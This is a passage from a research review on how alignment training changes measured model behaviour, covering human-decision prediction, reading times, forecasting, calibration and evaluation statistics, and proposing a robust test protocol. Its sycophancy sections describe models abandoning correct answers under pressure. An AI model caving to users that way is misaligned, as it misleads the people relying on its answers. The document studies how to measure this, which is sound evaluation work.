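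The 120 pairs of models and four kinds of game gave 480 possible comparisons, and two filters removed more than half. To pass, both models had to put an average of at least 80% of their probability on the decision words, and at least one had to reach a correlation of 0.3 with human decisions.

The first filter removes models that didn't give usable answers. The second is harder to justify because it selects pairs by the result under study. With neither filter, base models still won 380 to 100, so the direction of the result doesn't depend on the filters, but the ratio drops from 9.7 to 3.8. The persuasion result is less secure. The paper calls the base models' lead statistically significant at every filter setting, but its figures include a persuasion result of 39 to 28 with a p-value of 0.11.

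The comparisons also aren't independent, because all the models predicted the same decisions and 97 of the 235 comparisons involved Qwen models. The reported p-value of less than 10⁻⁴⁰ assumes independence, so it is far too small. The base models still won most comparisons in each of the seven largest model families.

### First rounds, one-shot games and lotteries

Aligned models did better when there was no history to read. These are the results when Shapira and colleagues separated the first round from the rest:

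| Game | Round 1: base wins, aligned wins | Later rounds: base wins, aligned wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32, 61 | 82, 4 |
| Negotiation | 33, 39 | 56, 1 |
| Persuasion | 23, 30 | 31, 8 |

Only the bargaining result is clearly beyond chance in the first round. It is also the study's cleanest reversal, because the game, metric and prompt format are the same in both columns.

The researchers then tested two kinds of decision with no history. On 2,416 matrix games that people played once, aligned models won 57 to 14, or 4.1 to 1. On 1,001 choices between lotteries, they won 62 to 28, or 2.2 to 1. One such choice is between a 60% chance of $10 (otherwise $2) and an 80% chance of $7 (otherwise $1). The metric also changed, because the researchers correlated each model's prediction with the share of people who chose an option, whereas in the multi-round games they used individual decisions.

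They explain the pattern by distinguishing normative theories, which describe how people should act, from descriptive theories, which describe how people do act. Human raters reward fair and sensible answers, so alignment should improve predictions where people follow the norm and worsen them where people bluff or retaliate. In the one-shot games, human choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Aligned models' predictions correlated with that equilibrium at 0.41 on average, compared with 0.28 for base models.

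This account uses "normative" to mean both equilibrium play and behavior that raters approve of, which can differ. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the equilibrium is mutual betrayal, but a rater would probably approve of cooperation. Training toward approved behavior should then move predictions away from the equilibrium, yet aligned models won on this type of game too.

The effect of history could also have a simpler explanation. Earlier rounds show how this player tends to decide, so they work somewhat like the worked examples that help base models on capability tests. Base models may be better at continuing such a pattern, whether or not the behavior violates a norm. Giving the models another player's history of the same length would help separate the two explanations.

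The one-shot and lottery results also need checking. For the one-shot games, the paper's list of individual results contains no correlation above 0.16, yet 71 pairs supposedly passed filters that required at least 0.3 in the main experiment. For the lotteries, the aligned models' lead doesn't extend to Qwen, the largest family, where the base model had the higher correlation in 21 of 32 pairs. Some of the biggest gains were in models whose base versions predicted lotteries poorly, such as Llama-3.1-8B, which rose from 0.19 to 0.67. Alignment may have helped these models understand the question, which wouldn't require any preference for norms.

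Even with these doubts, the results don't fit well with a general loss of ability, which should have made aligned models worse at everything. They also show why the claim that alignment harms the prediction of human behavior needs a condition. A researcher may do better with an aligned model when simulating the opening offer in a negotiation, but probably needs the base model to simulate the tenth round.

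### Brain recordings and reading times

Two 2023 studies had already reached different conclusions about whether instruction tuning makes models more like people. In *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023) tested 25 base and instruction-tuned models on text that people had read or heard in a brain scanner. They fitted a linear model to predict brain activity from a language model's internal activations, then measured the correlation between predicted and actual activity on held-out text. Instruction tuning raised this correlation by an average of 6.2%, with gains of 3.8% to 8.0% across three datasets.

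Some of the gain came from the extra text. When the researchers trained LLaMA-7B on the same examples with the instructions removed, its match with brain activity also improved, but by less.

*Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin, 2023) tests how well language models help to predict human reading times. People read a word more slowly when it is hard to predict, so a model's surprisal, −log₂ of the probability it gives the word, should help to predict how long they take. The researchers measured how much surprisal improved predictions that already used word length and frequency. They report that instruction tuning often makes this improvement smaller.

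The effect on individual models was mixed, however, and depended on the measure. On one set of stories, tuning improved the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2's score from 6.41 to 7.07 when the researchers used surprisal, but lowered it from 3.06 to 2.42 when they used entropy, which is the expected surprisal before the word appears. The Falcon models mostly improved with tuning.

Kuribayashi and colleagues found a consistent loss only when they compared how well each tuned model matched human reading times with the score expected of a base model that predicts text equally well. The tuned model scored lower in 32 of 34 cases. Among base models, those that predict text less well tend to match reading times better. Instruction tuning usually made models worse at predicting text, so by this trend their match with reading times should have improved.

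The two studies are compatible. Aw and colleagues also tested reading times and found no general improvement, with half of the models unchanged or worse. How closely activations resemble brain activity and how well word probabilities track reading speed are different measures, and "more human-like" is too vague a name for either.

### Forecasts at short and long range

Forecasting adds two more choices, the scoring rule and how far ahead the model has to look. The main conclusion of Merrill and colleagues, that more capable models make worse forecasts, depends on both. One common rule, the Brier score, applies to a yes-or-no question and is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) covers the whole range of possible values:

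CRPS = ∫ ( F(z) − 1[z ≥ y] )² dz,

where F(z) is the forecast chance of a value no higher than z, y is the actual value, and 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower is better for both rules.

Suppose two models each give a 90% chance of 100 infections, and there are 100. One gives the remaining 10% to 1,000 infections and the other to a million. Both models give a 10% chance that infections will exceed 500, so they get the same Brier score of 0.01 on that question, but their CRPS values are 9 and about 10,000.

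In a simulated strategy game, the correlation between models' general capability and their forecast quality under CRPS was +0.67 at the shortest range and −0.42 at the longest. On yes-or-no questions about the same game, it was +0.45. The format of the questions doesn't explain the reversal, because when the researchers converted the numerical forecasts for quantities that can collapse, such as a treasury, into yes-or-no ones, the correlation changed from −0.51 under CRPS to +0.50 under the Brier score.

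Those correlations compare aligned models with one another, so they don't measure the effects of alignment training. The evidence on alignment comes from the Llama 3.1 pairs and the simulated epidemics described earlier, and the damage there depends on the range. The table gives the ratio of the instruct model's median error to the base model's, and the share of epidemics on which the instruct model's error was at least ten times the base model's.

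| Steps ahead | 70B: ratio of medians, share | 405B: ratio of medians, share |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.80, 0% | 1.01, 0% |
| 90 | 1.14, 27% | 17.0, 51% |
| 210 | 1.19, 41% | 33.9, 63% |

At 16 steps, the smaller instruct model has the lower median error, but its mean error is 40% higher, and the paper reports neither difference as significant. A study limited to short forecasts would have found no clear evidence that alignment training worsens forecasts. Merrill and colleagues scored these pairs only with CRPS, so it is unknown whether the instruct models would also do worse on yes-or-no questions about the same epidemics.

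## What a robust test protocol would require

Most of the reversals described so far were found because researchers ran one more comparison, with a different baseline, prompt, grader or metric. A robust protocol would require researchers, before they see any scores, to plan those comparisons and define what would count as a loss, a gain or no difference.

### Requirements drawn from the failures

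The easiest requirement to meet is a written definition of the target quantity. An example is "the change in the share of GSM8K problems that the model solves in one attempt, from the SFT checkpoint to the DPO checkpoint, when each uses its own chat template". Writing this down stops a researcher from switching to another definition once the results are in.

Measuring the effect of a training stage requires testing the checkpoints immediately before and after it. Testing four checkpoints instead of two doubles the cost of the evaluation. To separate the effect of the preference objective from that of the extra data and training steps, a developer also has to train the control described earlier, a model that continues SFT for as long as preference tuning runs. This control is usually the most expensive item on the list, and outsiders can't train it for a closed model. Without it, they can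 still report that later training changed a score, but they can't attribute the change to human preferences.

Each model should answer the same questions both with a chat template and as plain text, with the same number of attempts, temperature and length limit. This doubles the number of answers to generate. If the aligned model scores higher than the unaligned one in one format and lower in the other, any claim about which performs better should specify the format.

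A robust protocol would require scoring the same stored outputs with a second answer extractor, which can be done on a laptop. Across 112 combinations of model pair, benchmark and prompt, the largest and smallest gains measured with public extractors on identical outputs differed by a median of 15 points. Lyu recommends that researchers name the extractor behind every number, report how often it finds an answer in the base model's outputs, and re-score the outputs with an extractor that reads both models' stated answers.

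Lyu relies on the second extractor only if it finds an answer in at least half of each model's outputs and the models' rates are within 20 percentage points of each other. The Llama pilot described earlier fails this test because the two rates were 27 points apart. An output without a readable answer counts as wrong, because excluding such outputs would inflate measured accuracy if the extractor skipped hard questions.

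Two extractors can miss the same answers, so someone should also read a sample of each model's outputs. This catches only large faults. If a reader checks 200 outputs and finds that the grader misjudged 20, the 95% confidence interval for the grader's error rate is about 6% to 14%, too wide to confirm a three-point alignment tax. Reading only the outputs on which the extractors disagree finds faults faster but misses faults they share.

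For diversity, a study should report how many outputs meet a stated quality threshold, how many of those are distinct, and how similar they are to each other. The last two measures are both needed because alignment training can increase the number of distinct acceptable outputs while also making them more similar. The extra work is in rating quality and checking those ratings against human judgment.

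Calibration studies need more than one confidence signal. Kim and Kang turned their results into a list of what to report when comparing token confidence with stated confidence:

- the prompt and decoding settings that produced the answer;
- confirmation that the token probabilities and the grade both refer to the model's own answer, not to the reference answer;
- the full prompt, including the chat template, under which the researchers read the token probabilities, and the point where the answer starts;
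- how they combined the probabilities of several tokens;
- the rule for marking an answer correct, and the answer format;
- a ranking metric such as AUROC beside ECE;
- the formula for ECE and its bins;
- paired intervals for the difference between the two signals;
- the source and exact wording of any answer that the researchers supplied for the model to rate.

Their measurements suggest that context matters most, since changing it moved the ECE gap between the signals by .287 on average. Changing how they combined token probabilities moved the gap by .05 to .06, and changing the ECE formula moved it by at most .027. A stricter marking rule moved it by .181 with the bare question but by only .005 with the original prompt. The effect of one choice can therefore depend on another, and varying choices one at a time may miss this.

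A sycophancy test needs to include any comparison its prompt templates leave out. Gupta and colleagues recommend that designers compare the prompts to see whether one names an answer that another doesn't. Designers should also check which turn of the conversation contains each instruction, because the same words can have different effects in different turns. Finally, they should report cases where the model abandons a right answer separately from cases where it corrects a wrong one.

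If the prompts differ in some unintended way, the test needs the missing version of the prompt, with everything else held fixed. For SycEval, this meant three conditions instead of two, or 50% more outputs. The test also needs several answers per question. A model that caves on 20% of draws still gives its original answer most of the time, so greedy decoding would record no caving.

### What the official guidance covers

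In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running evaluations, and analyzing and reporting results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the draft. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union.

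The Network's guidance supports several of the requirements above. The Network recommends that evaluators define in advance what they are measuring, run several trials per question, check automated graders against human judgments and keep full logs. It accepts different prompts and settings for different models as fair when the aim is to find out what each model can do, but scoring should always be the same.

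In studies of side effects, evaluators have to check the grader separately for each model, because the same grader can make far more mistakes on one model than on the other. Crayton's warning about pooled figures implies the same requirement. The Network is therefore too optimistic when it says that using the same grader ensures that evaluators compare the outputs and not differences in how they are judged.

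The guidance also excludes propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it excludes tests of sycophancy. It also excludes the interpretation of results. It does not cover how to choose training checkpoints, match controls in data and computation, measure diversity, or test for the absence of an effect.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) says that NIST's draft discusses sensitivity to prompts and suggests reporting results for individual questions, but doesn't cover asking a model for its confidence. The comment also recommends making repeated runs a basic requirement, because a model that always fails the same tasks can have the same average score as one that fails different tasks each time.

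Evan Miller's 2024 paper *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends paired comparisons, standard errors that account for related questions, and calculating beforehand how many questions are needed. These methods show how precise a score is, but they can't detect that an extractor took the answer from the wrong place. Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed benchmarks for construct validity, meaning whether a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. Ulurmak and Kurban report that only 16% of the 445 benchmark articles in that review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

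### Paired differences and sample size

Most studies of side effects give both models the same questions, and the statistics should take advantage of that. For question i, let dᵢ be the aligned model's score minus the baseline's. The estimated effect is the average of the dᵢ over n questions, and its standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the dᵢ. If every answer is simply right or wrong, then

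s² = (share of questions that only one model gets right) − (average difference)².

A standard deviation of 0.5 therefore means that the models differ in correctness on about a quarter of the questions.

To detect a difference of δ, a study needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · s² / δ²

questions. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With s = 0.5 and δ = 0.03, or three points, n is about 2,200. If the models answered two separate sets of questions, with accuracies of 70% and 67%, each set would need about 3,800.

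Many familiar tests are smaller than that. With s = 0.5, this is the smallest difference each would detect with 80% power:

| Test | Questions | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | about 26 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 6.3 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 3.9 points |

Drawing several answers per question reduces the number of questions needed, but only down to a limit. Suppose that 0.10 of the variance s² = 0.25 comes from real differences between questions and 0.15 from randomness in sampling. Five answers per question reduce the random part to 0.03, so 1,100 questions are enough to detect a three-point difference. Even with unlimited answers, the study would need about 870 questions. A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, describes statistical models that distinguish these sources of variation and estimate each question's difficulty, and applies them to 22 AI models on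 three benchmarks.

ECE and AUROC aren't averages over questions, so the simple formula for the standard error doesn't apply. Researchers can use a paired bootstrap instead. They randomly draw as many questions as the test contains, allowing repeats and keeping both models' answers to each question together, then recompute the difference between the models' scores. They repeat this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the 95% confidence interval. If several questions concern one passage, they should draw whole passages, because those questions aren't independent.

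Hariri and colleagues propose a Bayesian method that gives each model's success rate a credible interval, a range that probably contains the true rate. They treat a gap between two models as meaningful if the intervals don't overlap. This rule is cautious and would miss many small side effects. When the two scores are equally precise, it requires a gap of about 3.9 times the standard error of one score, whereas an ordinary test for independent scores requires 2.8 and a paired test often less.

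None of these intervals accounts for variation between training runs. A precise comparison of two checkpoints can show that one is worse, but a claim about preference tuning in general requires testing several runs or model families.

### Showing that there is no loss

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that training was harmless, because a small test can miss a large loss. To support a claim of no effect, a researcher first has to choose a margin, the largest change that would be too small to matter. An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out larger changes in either direction. The test passes if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

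Suppose the margin is two points and the measured difference is −0.3. With a standard error of 1 point, the interval runs from −1.9 to +1.3, which supports equivalence. With a standard error of 3 points, it runs from −5.2 to +4.6. Neither result is statistically significant, but the second is compatible with a five-point loss.

With s = 0.5 and no true difference, it takes about 2,400 questions to have 80% power to establish equivalence within three points, and about 21,000 to establish it within one point. A developer who cares only about losses can ignore the upper limit and needs about 1,700 questions for the three-point margin.

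Gupta and colleagues used such a test, with a margin chosen beforehand, to assess how moving SycEval's instruction affected Qwen3-4B. Claims of no alignment tax need the same kind of test. *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, a 2026 audit, shows how such claims could be checked. It examines 17 claims, from research papers, model cards, blogs and vendor documents, that compressing a language model left its quality practically unchanged. For each claim, it checks whether the source set a numerical margin independently of the result, and whether the source's test was large enough to detect the difference it called negligible. A claim that fails this audit may still be true, since the audit assesses only the evidence offered for it.

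### When to count a reversal

Kim and Kang count a reversal only if the 95% intervals under both protocols exclude zero. If alignment training has no effect under either protocol and the two estimates are independent, they will have opposite signs half the time, but both will be significant in opposite directions only about once in 800 studies.

The rule can also miss real reversals. If each protocol has an 80% chance of detecting its own effect, both will do so only 64% of the time. A study of reversals therefore needs more questions than a study of a single effect.

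Researchers should also report an interval for the change itself, D(p) − D(q). In Kim and Kang's experiment, this interval excluded zero for ECE in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, so changing the context nearly always affected the measured difference, but it clearly reversed which signal was better in only 8. The interval also helps researchers avoid the common mistake of concluding that two protocols differ because only one gives a significant result. If a loss of three points is significant under one protocol and a loss of two points isn't under another, the signs agree, and the protocols may not differ at all.

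### Running every defensible protocol

A specification curve, a form of multiverse analysis, can show whether a protocol's result is typical, which a comparison of two protocols can't. Researchers run every sensible combination of evaluation choices, plot the estimates from lowest to highest, and mark the choices behind each one in a chart below. They then report the median, the range, the shares of estimates that are positive and negative, and the share of each group whose intervals exclude zero.

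The list of specifications doesn't have to contain every combination, since some are invalid or redundant. But all the specifications on it have to refer to the same target quantity, or at least comparable ones, according to *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026). In alignment research, token confidence and stated confidence therefore belong on separate curves, as do pass@1 and pass@256. Putting either pair on one curve would make a difference in definitions look like instability.

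Researchers have begun to apply specification curves to language models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares direct prompting with the use of a scaffold, software that puts a model through additional steps. Its main curve covers every combination of three selections of benchmarks, three selections of models and two ways of treating unreadable answers, giving 18 specifications. An exploratory curve has 384. The standard errors in the first version of the main curve treated results as independent, and a corrected version groups results by test case. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) has a multiverse of 960 combinations, but it uses language models as one of its tools for measuring text rather than studying the models themselves. Neither analysis compares base models with aligned ones.

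If 70% of the protocols show a loss, that doesn't mean a loss is 70% likely, because the protocols reuse the same outputs and their number depends on which options the researcher listed. For example, adding five similar embedding models to a diversity study would give embedding-based results more weight without adding much evidence.

A shuffling test avoids treating the estimates as independent. The researcher swaps the two models' outputs on each question with a probability of one half, recomputes the whole curve, and repeats the process a few thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled curves contain at least as many losses as the real one, chance alone is unlikely to explain the losses. The test can't correct a fault that affects all the protocols, such as a grader that always favors polished writing.

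### A design for one claim

The claim that preference tuning reduces variety in stories could mean two things, so a study of it needs two target quantities. One is the number of different acceptable stories that a user gets from 32 requests. The other is the share of pairs of acceptable stories, written for the same prompt, that differ in plot. These are the choices for a possible study with an open 8-billion-parameter model:

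| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Model | SFT checkpoint, DPO checkpoint, control with continued SFT | 3 |
| Format | Chat template, plain instruction | 2 |
| Temperature | 0.7, 1.0 | 2 |
| **Arms that generate stories** | | **12** |
| Quality threshold | Lenient, strict | 2 |
| Quality judge | Two language models | 2 |
| Test for the same plot | Two embedding models, one language model judge | 3 |
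| **Ways to score the stored stories** | | **12** |

The main comparison is between the DPO model and the control, which received the same amount of further training on the preferred stories. The comparison between the DPO model and the original SFT checkpoint has separate curves. Two target quantities and two baselines make four curves. Each curve has 48 specifications (four combinations of format and temperature multiplied by 12 ways of scoring), for 192 estimates in all.

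The statistical unit is the prompt, because stories written for the same prompt aren't independent. If the difference in the number of acceptable stories has a standard deviation of 5 across prompts, detecting an average difference of one story takes about 200 prompts. The 12 arms then produce 76,800 stories, or about 38 million tokens at 500 tokens per story.

Comparing every pair of stories with a language model judge would take 1.2 million readings. The judge can instead read all 32 stories for a prompt at once and group them by plot, which takes 2,400 readings. People should check a sample of these groupings from each model and use the same sample to set the embedding models' cutoffs, which must be the same for all three models that write the stories. One of these models may produce fewer than two acceptable stories for some prompts, leaving no pair to compare. The plan needs a rule for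 such prompts, such as dropping them for every model and reporting how many were dropped.

Comparing the curves helps to identify the cause of a reversal. If the sign differs between the chat template and the plain instruction under every scoring method, the effect probably depends on the format. If the sign differs between judges scoring the same stories, the scoring is the likely cause, and human readers can help decide which judge to trust.

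This design trains each model only once. Three DPO runs and three control runs from the same SFT checkpoint would make seven models, including the checkpoint, and 28 arms. The amount of text to generate would still be modest, but the additional training would cost far more than the evaluation.

### Objections

The Network does not settle which steps evaluators with limited resources should take first, but the failures described in earlier sections suggest an order. The first steps would be to state the target quantity, store outputs and use a second extractor, which take very little effort and could have exposed some of the largest errors. Adding a second prompt format would come next. New training runs are worth the resources mainly when the claim is about one particular training method.

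Alternative analyses are also getting cheaper to write. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) found that AI agents independently testing the same hypothesis on the same data reached widely differing conclusions, as human teams had in earlier studies, but at a fraction of the cost. Such agents could produce a specification curve without anyone listing the options by hand. They could also give a researcher hundreds of results to choose from, so the paper recommends publishing the whole range and the exact prompts.

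Checking only the doubtful cases might save money, but it could miss large differences that depend on evaluation choices. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) says sensitivity analysis is most informative for models in the middle of a ranking, where positions are least stable. In a comparison of base and aligned models, however, a large difference can also be unstable, as when the 33-point loss nearly vanished with worked examples.

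Another objection is that hundreds of irrelevant protocols can obscure the result of the relevant one. *IPMAN* (2026) discusses a multiverse analysis of political science with 3.6 billion specifications, which suggested that the field's findings weren't robust. Removing most of the unjustified specifications made the estimates more stable. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) re-examined three well-known multiverses and kept only specifications that fit an explicit account of cause and effect. One finding still looked fragile, the instability of the second came from unjustified specifications, and the conclusion about the third reversed.

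The objection is therefore a good reason to keep the list short, but not to run only one protocol. Every option should have a reason that a critic could examine. Researchers have to settle the list before they see the results, because a filter chosen afterward can remove inconvenient estimates as easily as invalid ones.

Some developers may argue that only the deployed format matters, and for decisions about releasing a product they are largely right. A developer who ships a model with a fixed template has little use for its score without that template. Kim and Kang likewise recommend measuring confidence under the prompt an application will use, because a threshold set in one context doesn't carry over to another.

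The grader also needs checking, since customers don't read answers through the developer's extractor. A result for one product can't support a general claim such as "alignment reduces diversity," because other developers will use different templates and the same company may change its own next month.

### Preregistration and released outputs

Preregistration means writing down a study's methods and objectives before collecting data. The Network's glossary describes it as best practice for AI evaluation, and includes the review and approval of planned experiments before evaluators start work with the model. For a study of side effects, the plan should state the target quantity, the main protocol, the alternatives, the margin for "no effect" and the rule for counting a reversal.

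Lyu's study shows how such a commitment can limit a claim. Before generating outputs from the 32-billion-parameter pair, Lyu declared that a format share below 40% would restrict the main finding to models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. The share was far below 40%. Without the declaration, the larger pair would have been easier to dismiss as an exception.

A plan also fixes how many tests a statistical correction has to account for. Under Holm's method, a common correction, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.0083 in a group of six tests, but below 0.0012 in a group of 41. That is why Gupta and colleagues' result for the formatting instruction, with its p-value of 0.0059, survived only the correction for six tests. Readers can give the smaller group more weight if the researchers chose it beforehand.

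Researchers who preregister a study can still do trial runs, which they need to find broken prompts and graders. The Network recommends using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% of the test for tuning the prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the final result. Keeping these sets separate prevents overfitting, but the proportions leave only 100 to 150 of MATH-500's questions for the final test, enough to detect a difference of 11 to 14 points. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says absolute numbers matter more. Researchers studying small side effects should reserve enough questions for the final test before deciding how many to use for tuning.

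The guidance also suggests using the exploratory questions to check that results are consistent with published scores. The tuning questions would be better for this, because five exploratory questions are far too few to detect even a 15-point discrepancy like the one in *Spurious Rewards*.

Released outputs let other researchers apply a new grader years later without access to the models. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for such releases. Item-level results would also expose errors that averages hide, such as the apparently copied rows in Munjal and colleagues' medical tables. Useful records include every prompt and response, the grader's decisions, the sampling settings, and the model and code versions.

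Because of size limits, only eight of Lyu's 264 output files accompany the paper, and the others are available on request. Lyu published a cryptographic hash for each file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, so readers can confirm that a file they receive later is the one Lyu scored.

Once a test's questions and answers are public, they can end up in a later model's training data. The Network advises keeping questions or answers private to reduce that risk. Researchers with a private test can still publish the hashes and item-level scores, and let an independent group re-grade the full outputs under an agreement not to share them.
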